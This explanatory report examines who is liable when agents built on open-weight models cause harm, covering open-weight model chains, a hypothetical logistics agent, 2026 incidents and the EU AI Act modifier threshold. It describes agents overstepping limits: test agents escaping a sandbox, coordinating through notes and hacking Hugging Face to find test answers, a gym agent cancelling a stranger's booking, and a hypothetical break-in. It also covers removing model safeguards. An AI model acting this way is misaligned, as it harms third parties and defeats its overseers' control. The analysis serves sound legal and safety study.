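# Who is responsible when an agent built on an open-weight AI model causes harm: the developer or the deployer?

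## Open-weight models, the people who handle them, and an example

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the parameters set during training, anyone can download, run and alter. Firms build such models into agents, which are systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, code or payments. When an agent harms somebody, several parties have usually contributed. One organisation trained and released the model, someone else may have altered it, a website distributed it, and a business connected it to the tools it used to cause the harm. How to divide responsibility among them remains unsettled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, that it is unclear who should be held responsible when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes.

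### What a developer gives up on release

A model's weights are the numbers that its training produces, and running the model takes little else. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so other people can run the model themselves. Customers of a closed model never get the weights and instead send requests to the developer's servers, which return answers. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The larger has about 117 billion weights in a file of a little over 60 gigabytes, and it fits on a single high-end graphics card. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open-source", since most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves, and some attach restrictive licences.

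Businesses have good reasons to want the weights file. They can keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt the model to a language or trade that no large developer serves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that nobody else can later change or retire a model a business depends on. Unfortunately, this also applies to a model that turns out to be dangerous.

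*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI products. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because downloaded copies keep working whatever OpenAI decides. When the paper was written, people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that distributes models.

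A partial recall is still possible. A host (a site that distributes weights or a cloud service that runs them for others) can take a model down. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, halting downloads slows a model's spread, and Bengio and colleagues consider removal a real barrier to casual wrongdoers. But anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

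The developer of an open-weight model loses the ability to monitor its use as well as to control it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models: more people get access, they can customise the model more freely, they can run it locally, and the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, ban an account or shut the whole service down. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could retrain its released models, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that the developer cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source,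 which matters for liability.

If a court asks what the developer could have done differently, it will mostly be looking at decisions made before release, when the developer chose the training data, the safeguards, the tests and the publication date. OpenAI, for example, retrained gpt-oss-120b for dangerous biological and cyber tasks to see how far an attacker could get. It released the original model after concluding that even the retrained version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. After release, the developer can still issue warnings, documentation and corrections, but it keeps full control only over copies that run on its own servers.

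### Safeguards inside the model and controls around it

Two kinds of protection can stop an agent from doing harm. The developer trains model safeguards into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Whoever runs the model builds system controls around it, such as permissions, filters, logs, human approval, and a way to stop it. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model safeguards but not the system controls.

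OpenAI therefore tells businesses that in some settings they will have to add their own protections to match those built into its hosted products. It chose the title "model card" over "system card" because many other people would build and maintain the eventual systems. Some developers publish a content filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off. AISI still considers such add-ons useful against accidents and unsophisticated wrongdoers, and as a starting point for firms that build products.

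The safeguards in a model's weights may not last after release. Some people remove them deliberately, while others lose them unintentionally through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. A firm might fine-tune a model only to teach it the firm's forms and vocabulary, yet Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data weakened a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at best make removal laborious, to a degree that has to be tested by experiment.

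This complicates a defence that each side will want to use. After the same incident, the developer may truthfully say that it shipped a safe model and somebody else made it unsafe, and the business that it relied on a safe model and did not know that ordinary training would change it.

### From the developer to the victim

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps the parties that handle an open-weight model. It followed a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, held with the software-sharing site GitHub. The chain starts with the developer, which trained the model and released its weights. The model may then pass through one or more modifiers, meaning anyone who alters the released weights. Each modifier decides what further training to do, whether to test the model again afterwards, and whether to tell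 the next person what has changed.

The host decides which models to list, how to label them and when to remove them. A host that only offers downloads knows little about how people then use the models, but a cloud service that runs a model for its customers can watch usage and cut a customer off. Srikumar and colleagues observe that such a service has powers close to those of the business that builds the application.

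That business is the deployer, the firm or person that builds a model into an agent or runs the agent. It has the most immediate control over what the agent can do, because it picks the model, connects the tools, sets the permissions, and decides which actions need a human's approval. A model with no access to a payment account cannot spend money, even if its safeguards have badly degraded. The user then gives the agent a task and may or may not watch it work. Inside a company, the user is often an employee of the deployer, which makes the two hard to separate.

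The injured third party comes last. This party did not choose the model or the tools or accept anyone's terms of use, but may still have controlled something. If an agent broke into a business's website, for example, the business was in charge of the site's security, and the defendants will probably point this out.

Real chains are less orderly than this. Steps happen in parallel or more than once, and one firm may fill several roles. The developer of a closed model often does the training, hosting and monitoring, which Srikumar and colleagues note may simplify accountability but also concentrate control. With an open model, every party can reasonably believe that someone else is dealing with a risk, and Srikumar and colleagues cite studies in which responsibility fell "through the cracks" this way. Casper and colleagues add that modifications often happen in several countries, and that any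 participant in a long chain can introduce harmful behaviour that those further along do not expect.

### Duties beforehand and payment afterwards

The law can hold these parties responsible through regulation or liability. Regulation imposes duties in advance, such as testing a model or keeping records, and an authority can fine a party that neglects them even if nobody is harmed. Liability applies after an injury, and the victim can ask a court to make someone else pay for it. Fines normally go to the state, so a victim who wants compensation has to bring a liability claim. Regulation may also affect that claim, since a firm that ignored its regulatory duties will find it harder to argue that it was careful.

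Four legal ideas recur in disputes about liability. Under negligence, a party must pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must pay even without proof that it was careless. To establish causation, the victim must connect the harm to the conduct or defect at issue, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened without it. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, which must then pursue the others for their shares.

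Responsibility depends heavily on which legal standard a court applies. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo considers American courts unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Monitoring effectively drops off that list for the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot monitor copies that run on other people's machines. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for hosts and deployers whose choices contributed to the harm. This view seems easiest to accept for a closed model, whose developer can still intervene when an accident happens, while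 for an open-weight model it has to rest on what the developer did beforehand.

### A logistics firm and its agent

Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model and the agent harms another company. An invented example makes the question more concrete.

A logistics firm downloads an open-weight model from a hosting site and runs it on its own servers. It connects the model to email, a web browser and a payment account, so that the agent can book loading slots at suppliers' warehouses. The firm caps the agent's spending and logs its actions, but it does not limit what the agent may do on other companies' websites, and no human approves individual steps. An employee tells the agent to get a slot for the next morning, but the supplier's booking system shows none free. Although nobody at the firm has asked it to break in, the agent finds a flaw in the system, breaks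 in, deletes another customer's booking and takes the slot. The supplier, which is also a company, has to shut the system down for repairs and compensate the customer, and it wants to recover these costs.

As the developer released it, the model had safeguards against breaking into other people's systems. How they disappeared depends on the variant.

In variant A, the firm fine-tuned the model on its own shipping records to make it better at paperwork. The training weakened the model's safeguards, but the firm did not notice because it tested the new version only on paperwork.

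In variant B, the firm removed the safeguards on purpose because the original model kept refusing steps that the staff thought were harmless.

In variant C, the firm downloaded a copy that a stranger had already stripped of its safeguards and uploaded under a pseudonym, and it made no changes of its own. Such copies are easy to find. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts thousands of them on Hugging Face, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss. People commonly label these copies "uncensored", so the firm may well have known that the safeguards were gone, or could have found out.

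The break-in is plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes the models look more capable than they would on a defended network, but a small supplier's booking system may have no active defenders either.

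Something similar has already happened with a closed model. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes how an Australian user asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on Anthropic's Claude, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another person from a waitlist, which the user had never requested. The user could not have altered Claude's weights, having no access to them. That an agent can do this with unaltered weights matters for causation in all three variants. If the logistics firm's agent would have broken in even with its original safeguards, then removing them did not cause the supplier's loss, and the safeguards the developer trained in and the controls the firm left out become more relevant.

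The firm's state of mind is also hard to classify. Srikumar and colleagues want policy to distinguish reckless use, which stems from misguided or uninformed action, from intentional misuse, and they count removing safeguards as misuse. Variant A is at worst reckless. In variant B, people removed the safeguards deliberately but meant no harm, so the case has elements of both. In variant C, the stranger acted deliberately, but the supplier may never identify the stranger, who may also have no money. If the stranger and the firm are jointly and severally liable, the supplier can collect the whole sum from the firm, which then has to look for the stranger itself.

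## Agent incidents of 2026 and who controlled what

In the logistics example, one firm runs an agent on a model that another trained, and each controls part of what happens. Control was less divided in some incidents of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had trained the models, switched off some of their protections and run the agents itself. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer also controls nearly everything, but somebody else trained the model. The Australian gym booking falls between these cases.

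| Control | Hugging Face breach | Gym booking | Attack with a privately run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer until release, then anyone with a copy |
| Tools and permissions | OpenAI | The user, with OpenClaw's software | The attacker |
| Monitoring the model | OpenAI | Anthropic and the user | The attacker |
| Stopping the agent | OpenAI | Anthropic or the user | The attacker |
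| Security of the target | Hugging Face | The booking software's provider | The victim |

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack before it releases them. To measure their full ability, it turns off some protections, including the filters that keep customers from using a model for dangerous cyber work. A sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the public internet, is supposed to keep the tests safe. The July tests used two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling with full safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

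The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents stuck on tasks they could not complete began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

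The agents were looking for the answers to their test and reasoned that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke in, using both weaknesses in the site's own systems and login details that its customers had left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also used four accounts on four other public services. They also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

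The extent of the harm to outsiders is less clear. Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's assurance that customer data was safe refers to its own customers.

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realise that its agents were behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd behaviour in the research environment. The following day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the theft. By then the agents had been accessing the internet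 for twelve days. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that Hugging Face had called in the FBI before OpenAI knew of its own role.

Once OpenAI knew, it stopped the hacking tests, locked away the research model's weights and, by 25 July, had ended all training and use of that model. A developer that had already published a model's weights could not lock them away or end all use of the model.

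Responsibility is comparatively easy to divide here because OpenAI has no modifier or separate deployer to blame. Some Hugging Face customers contributed by being careless with their login details, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in the server software, made by JFrog, also contributed. But none of these parties chose to run hacking agents with reduced safeguards, and none could have halted the test in June.

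OpenAI also maintains that the system-level guardrails in its commercial products would have detected that the agents' behaviour was unsafe. If so, the absence of those guardrails mattered a great deal. This should worry anyone who builds on open weights, since a downloaded model, much like the setup in OpenAI's test, starts without them.

### California's case against OpenAI

In early August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served its own subpoena on 30 September and went to court on 16 November.

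The suit, People v. OpenAI Foundation, names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but broke its own policies and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet.

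California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. OpenAI's chronology gives this some support. It includes the internet access in May and the alert in June, and the company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It is harder to establish what staff understood at the time, and a court may well have to decide whether they should have understood more.

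California also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the rest, so it is hard to judge from the count how serious they were.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. If the problem is common, OpenAI looks less unusual, but it also has a harder time arguing that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

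The case is at an early stage, and California has yet to prove its allegations. It is seeking court orders to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution of improperly obtained money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by misleading statement, but the court orders probably matter more than the penalties. California is not seeking damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover its cleanup costs.

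Two of California's arguments could also apply to open-weight models. The foreseeability argument fits a deployer who strips a model's safeguards and then leaves it unsupervised, as the logistics firm does in variant B. Like OpenAI, the firm removed protections for a practical reason and meant no harm. The argument about misleading assurances could apply to a developer that overstates how well its safeguards will survive release. OpenAI would have a fairly good defense against that charge for gpt-oss-120b, because it warned in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the model. Neither argument settles whether publishing the weights is itself careless, because OpenAI never released the research model.

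### A private user's agent

More parties could be blamed for the gym booking, and much less was at stake. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, gives the fuller account. After the agent had booked classes beyond the gym's time limit, the user, known only as Andrew, asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The agent tried cancelling the place of the person at the top, which worked and moved Andrew from fourth to third. He told it to put the other customer back, but it could not.

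Andrew did ask about jumping the queue, but not by disadvantaging anyone else, and he apparently did not expect the agent to test the idea on a real person. Requiring his approval before the agent changed someone else's booking would have prevented the harm. A warning from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, recommends this kind of human review (ASD, 2026). It also advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to avoid giving them broad access.

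The evidence is weaker than in the Hugging Face case. It comes largely from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers online doubted his story. The Directorate responded to the original ABC News report but does not describe an investigation of its own. Still, the alleged flaw was simple, and nothing in the account is beyond current agents.

The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists four parties that might be liable: the user, the developers of OpenClaw, the company behind the model, and the gym. The agent itself cannot be liable because, as the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News, software is not a legal person.

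The case against the booking software is strong because it reportedly did not check whether a customer was entitled to cancel someone else's place. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI did not create this weakness and only found it faster than a human would have. She seems right about the flaw, but it probably doesn't fully explain the harm. The flaw made the harm easier to cause, but that doesn't make exploiting it acceptable. Most gym members would presumably never have looked for it, let alone used it on a stranger.

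Shafiabady also faulted OpenClaw for giving a model tools and web access without strong guardrails. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, answered that the same thing could happen with any software that connects a model to tools, and that the latest models from the top labs usually reject such behaviour. He is in effect relying on the model's developer to prevent it. This position is weak when the software lets users choose the model, because they may pick an older one or an open-weight one whose safeguards have been removed.

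Anthropic could have cut Andrew off, but if he had been running an open-weight model at home, only he could have stopped the agent. Senator Josh Hawley has announced a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Both provisions would apply to OpenAI in the Hugging Face breach, but to different parties in the gym case, where it is doubtful that either party was reckless.

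### Attacks with open-weight models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November 2026 of attacks that use cheap open-weight models. Responsibility is in principle simplest in such attacks, since the person running the agent wants to cause the harm and ought to pay for it. But a victim may be unable to find that person or collect any money, and will then turn to the developer, the host, or whoever removed the model's safeguards. A claim against any of them depends heavily on which model the agent ran on and whether its original safeguards were intact.

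OpenAI's records made it possible to answer both questions about the Hugging Face breach. The two companies matched the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI could then work out which model had taken which steps and disclose which protections had been off. In the gym case, the user volunteered the story, but the model's identity is still slightly uncertain. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, identifies it as Claude Opus 4.6, while Steinberger said nobody had specified the exact model.

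An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no reason to disclose anything. The victim's logs may record what the agent did, but they may not identify the model, because different models can take the same steps. The developer has no record of the requests. A host's download records may list too many people to identify the attacker, who could also have got a copy of the model elsewhere.

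Investigators who seize the attacker's computer can learn more by comparing the weights on it with the published ones. If the files match, nobody altered the model, and either its safeguards failed or the attacker found a way around them. If they differ, somebody changed the model, but the comparison alone doesn't identify who did it or establish that the original would have refused, as the developer would want to show.

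This helps to explain why the best-documented agent incidents of 2026 involve closed models. Their developers have records to examine, and regulators know whom to subpoena. Incidents involving agents built on open weights are harder to trace, and fewer people are in a position to report them, so the lack of well-documented cases doesn't show that these agents cause less harm. The Hugging Face breach may preview what they could do. GPT-5.6 Sol took part with reduced safeguards, and if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI measured on hacking tasks, comparable open-weight models should appear around the turn of the year.

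Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, suggests a way to spare victims some of this investigation. American courts could treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, and hold the hosting provider and the user jointly and severally liable however careful they were. If the agent runs on a rented cloud service, the victim would have a second and probably richer defendant. There would be no second defendant if the attacker runs the model on a private machine, because the attacker is then both host and user.

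Unlike most victims of a deliberate attack, the supplier in the logistics example knows whom to sue, because the agent took a loading slot for an identifiable firm. But the supplier does not know whether the model lost its safeguards by accident, by the firm's choice or because a stranger removed them, and the evidence is on the firm's servers. The agent's logs would show the break-in. To tell variants A, B and C apart, the supplier would also need the weights the firm was running, their source, and a record of any training the firm did afterwards.

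## The EU AI Act on models: when does a modifier become the provider?

If the logistics firm does business in the European Union, its position depends partly on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The supplier cannot use the Act to recover its repair costs. But the Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks), and the European Commission can fine a provider that neglects them. The developer that releases a model is normally its provider, but a firm that modifies the model may take on some or all of that role.

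The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces the rules on models and will apply its own interpretation. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, not liability law, so a firm's status as a provider would not settle a claim for damages.

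### What the provider of a model owes

A provider develops a general-purpose AI model, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges money or is based in Europe. When a developer uploads a model to a download site, the European Commission treats the developer, not the host, as the provider, so Hugging Face has none of a provider's duties for models that other people upload.

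Nearly any model that can run a useful agent is general-purpose in this sense. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models with only about a billion parameters can meet that compute threshold.

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider four duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists. The provider must keep technical documentation about the model's training and testing, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint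 a representative inside it.

Developers of open-source models can be exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, neither of which has much bearing on whether an agent breaks into a booking system. The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and the economy, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model has already been fairly transparent.

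To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model. A research-only licence fails, as does one that requires large companies to negotiate separate terms. The developer may not charge for the model or offer it only on its own website with paid access or advertising. The licence may still include proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights.

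The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this figure. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and attack.

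It makes sense to treat these models differently. Openness can substitute for paperwork because it lets outsiders inspect the model, but inspection doesn't make a dangerous capability safer, and publishing the weights gives more people access to it. The Commission also doesn't let developers use safeguards to take a model out of the class, though they can count them towards their duty to reduce risk. This seems right, especially for open weights, since anyone who downloads the model may remove the safeguards.

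### The one-third threshold

The Act allows that modifying a model can create a new one, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modified model differs significantly from the original in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 also set a computing threshold for modifiers.

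For many large language models, the Commission approximates training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Suppose the logistics firm's model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP. If the firm fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of shipping records, it uses

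6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

which is some 240,000 times below the threshold. Going through the records ten times instead of once would multiply the figure by ten and make no practical difference. To become a provider on this test, the firm would need about 2.4 trillion tokens, a third of what the developer itself would have used.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The thresholds for a model with 70 billion parameters are as follows.

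| What the modifier knows | Threshold | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.9 trillion |

Under the middle row, the same model's threshold drops by a factor of 30 if its developer keeps the training compute secret. Oddly, this means a modifier can become a provider because the developer withheld that figure. The logistics firm isn't affected, since it is still about 8,000 times below the lower threshold.

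The Commission's April 2025 draft proposed a lower threshold of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's legal summary, *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That is about a tenth of the lower fallback figure in the final version. Even the draft threshold was far above ordinary business fine-tuning, and the firm would have been about 700 times below it.

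The threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's analysis, points out that further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. The developer remains responsible for the same model from the start of its main training run.

A modifier who becomes a provider has fewer obligations than the original developer. It must document its changes and the new training data, and its copyright policy and public summary need only cover that data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. In practice, it is hard to test only the modification for systemic risk, because the risk depends on how the whole model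 behaves after the change.

Developers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply to anyone who significantly changes such a model after the 2025 date, for their changes. The modifier may therefore have to document its changes to a model that the developer has not yet documented.

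Compute is an appealing test because a modifier can calculate it before starting work. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities and that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), a group of compliance professionals, object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that compute can be difficult for modifiers to measure and can miss changes that need little of it but greatly alter a model's behaviour and risks. The second objection is the serious one for open-weight models. A firm that removes all of a model's refusals may not become a provider, because the change takes little compute, even though a firm that uses far more compute to teach the model Finnish may become one.

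### Does removing safeguards change a model's systemic risk?

The argument for treating someone who removes a model's safeguards as a provider starts from the Commission's guidelines, under which a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is sufficient by itself and the one-third figure is only indicative. Endal and colleagues therefore regard the change in the model as the overarching rule. They cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who count jailbreaking a model by manipulating its parameters as a substantial modification. On this view, a model that used to refuse to help with cyberattacks and now complies presents a significantly different risk, even if the change took only an afternoon.

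The Commission's General FAQ supports the other reading. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The Act's definition of systemic risk also supports this reading, because it ties the risk to a model's high-impact capabilities. A model stripped of its safeguards has much the same capabilities as before but refuses less. The Commission insists that safeguards cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk class, so one could argue that removing them doesn't change the relevant risk either.

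That last argument is weaker than it seems, because a modification can raise the risk without changing whether the model belongs in the class. The Commission ignores safeguards when it decides whether a model belongs, but it still expects the provider to reduce the risk, and safeguards are one way to do so. The Act's definition also refers to reasonably foreseeable harmful effects, which presumably become more likely once the model stops refusing harmful requests.

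The threshold's purpose offers a better argument against treating someone who removes a model's safeguards as a provider. The European Commission justifies shifting Article 55 duties to a large-scale modifier by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification will change the systemic risk. But removing safeguards is one of the most foreseeable modifications. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b for dangerous tasks before releasing it because it expected others to try. If foreseeability is the test, the developer has to plan for copies without safeguards, and the person who removes the safeguards doesn't become a provider.

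This would leave a deliberate wrongdoer with fewer duties under the model rules than a well-meaning firm that trains at scale, which is hard to defend. The opposite result has problems too. Because the test concerns the effect on the model and not the modifier's intentions, a firm that weakened the safeguards by accident could have to notify the Commission without knowing it. The Commission would also face a very large number of new providers, many of them hobbyists.

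For now, the narrower reading is probably the better guide to what the Commission will do, because it matches the Commission's advice to businesses. But the FAQ is no more binding than the guidelines, whose wording leaves room to pursue someone who strips a highly capable model and distributes it widely. A court could also reject either reading if it were challenged.

### What remains with the developer

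Most modifications fall below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a model modified in this way. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider is responsible, even if it had no part in the change, unless the modifier places the model on the market under its own name or trademark.

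The developer of a closed model can manage this because customers usually fine-tune the model on the developer's servers and under a contract. Orrick suggests that such contracts require customers to report their modifications, accept audits and cover any resulting fines. These terms don't work well for open weights, because people download them without negotiating a contract and the Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the developer about their changes. If the developer writes heavy reporting duties or restrictions on modification into the licence, it may also lose the open-source exemption.

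The same difficulty affects the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that developers can sign to show they comply with Articles 53 and 55. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have committed to it, according to Endal and colleagues. Signatories must update a model's documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model, and Orrick notes that the accompanying form includes questions about modified or fine-tuned models. A developer can answer these for its own versions, but it can at best describe whichever of the thousands of derivatives on Hugging Face it happens to find.

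Foreseeable modification matters more under the risk duties. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, and in its reasoning on the one-third threshold, the Commission assumes that the provider can account for smaller changes in advance. For an open-weight model, that should mean testing how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it or removes its safeguards, and considering the results when deciding on release, because some users will run modified versions.

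When something goes wrong, the European Commission will focus on whether a developer that signed the Code has kept its commitments, and may reduce a fine because of those commitments. Developers that don't sign must explain how they comply by other means. They can expect more requests for information and access, including questions about modifications throughout a model's life.

A developer can also try to keep its model out of the EU. If it first releases the model elsewhere and a European firm builds it into a system for use in the EU, the Commission will still treat the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. If the developer has done so, the firm that builds the system becomes the model's provider.

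This would change the logistics firm's legal position far more than any fine-tuning it could do. The firm would become the provider of a model it never trained and, if the model had systemic risk, would have to carry out the tests and risk assessments required by Article 55. It would probably lack the information to do so. A business could therefore acquire the duties of an AI laboratory by ignoring a licence term that excludes Europe. The exclusion has to be genuine, though, and a developer that offers the model to European users while excluding them in the small print would have a weak case.

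### Enforcement since August 2026

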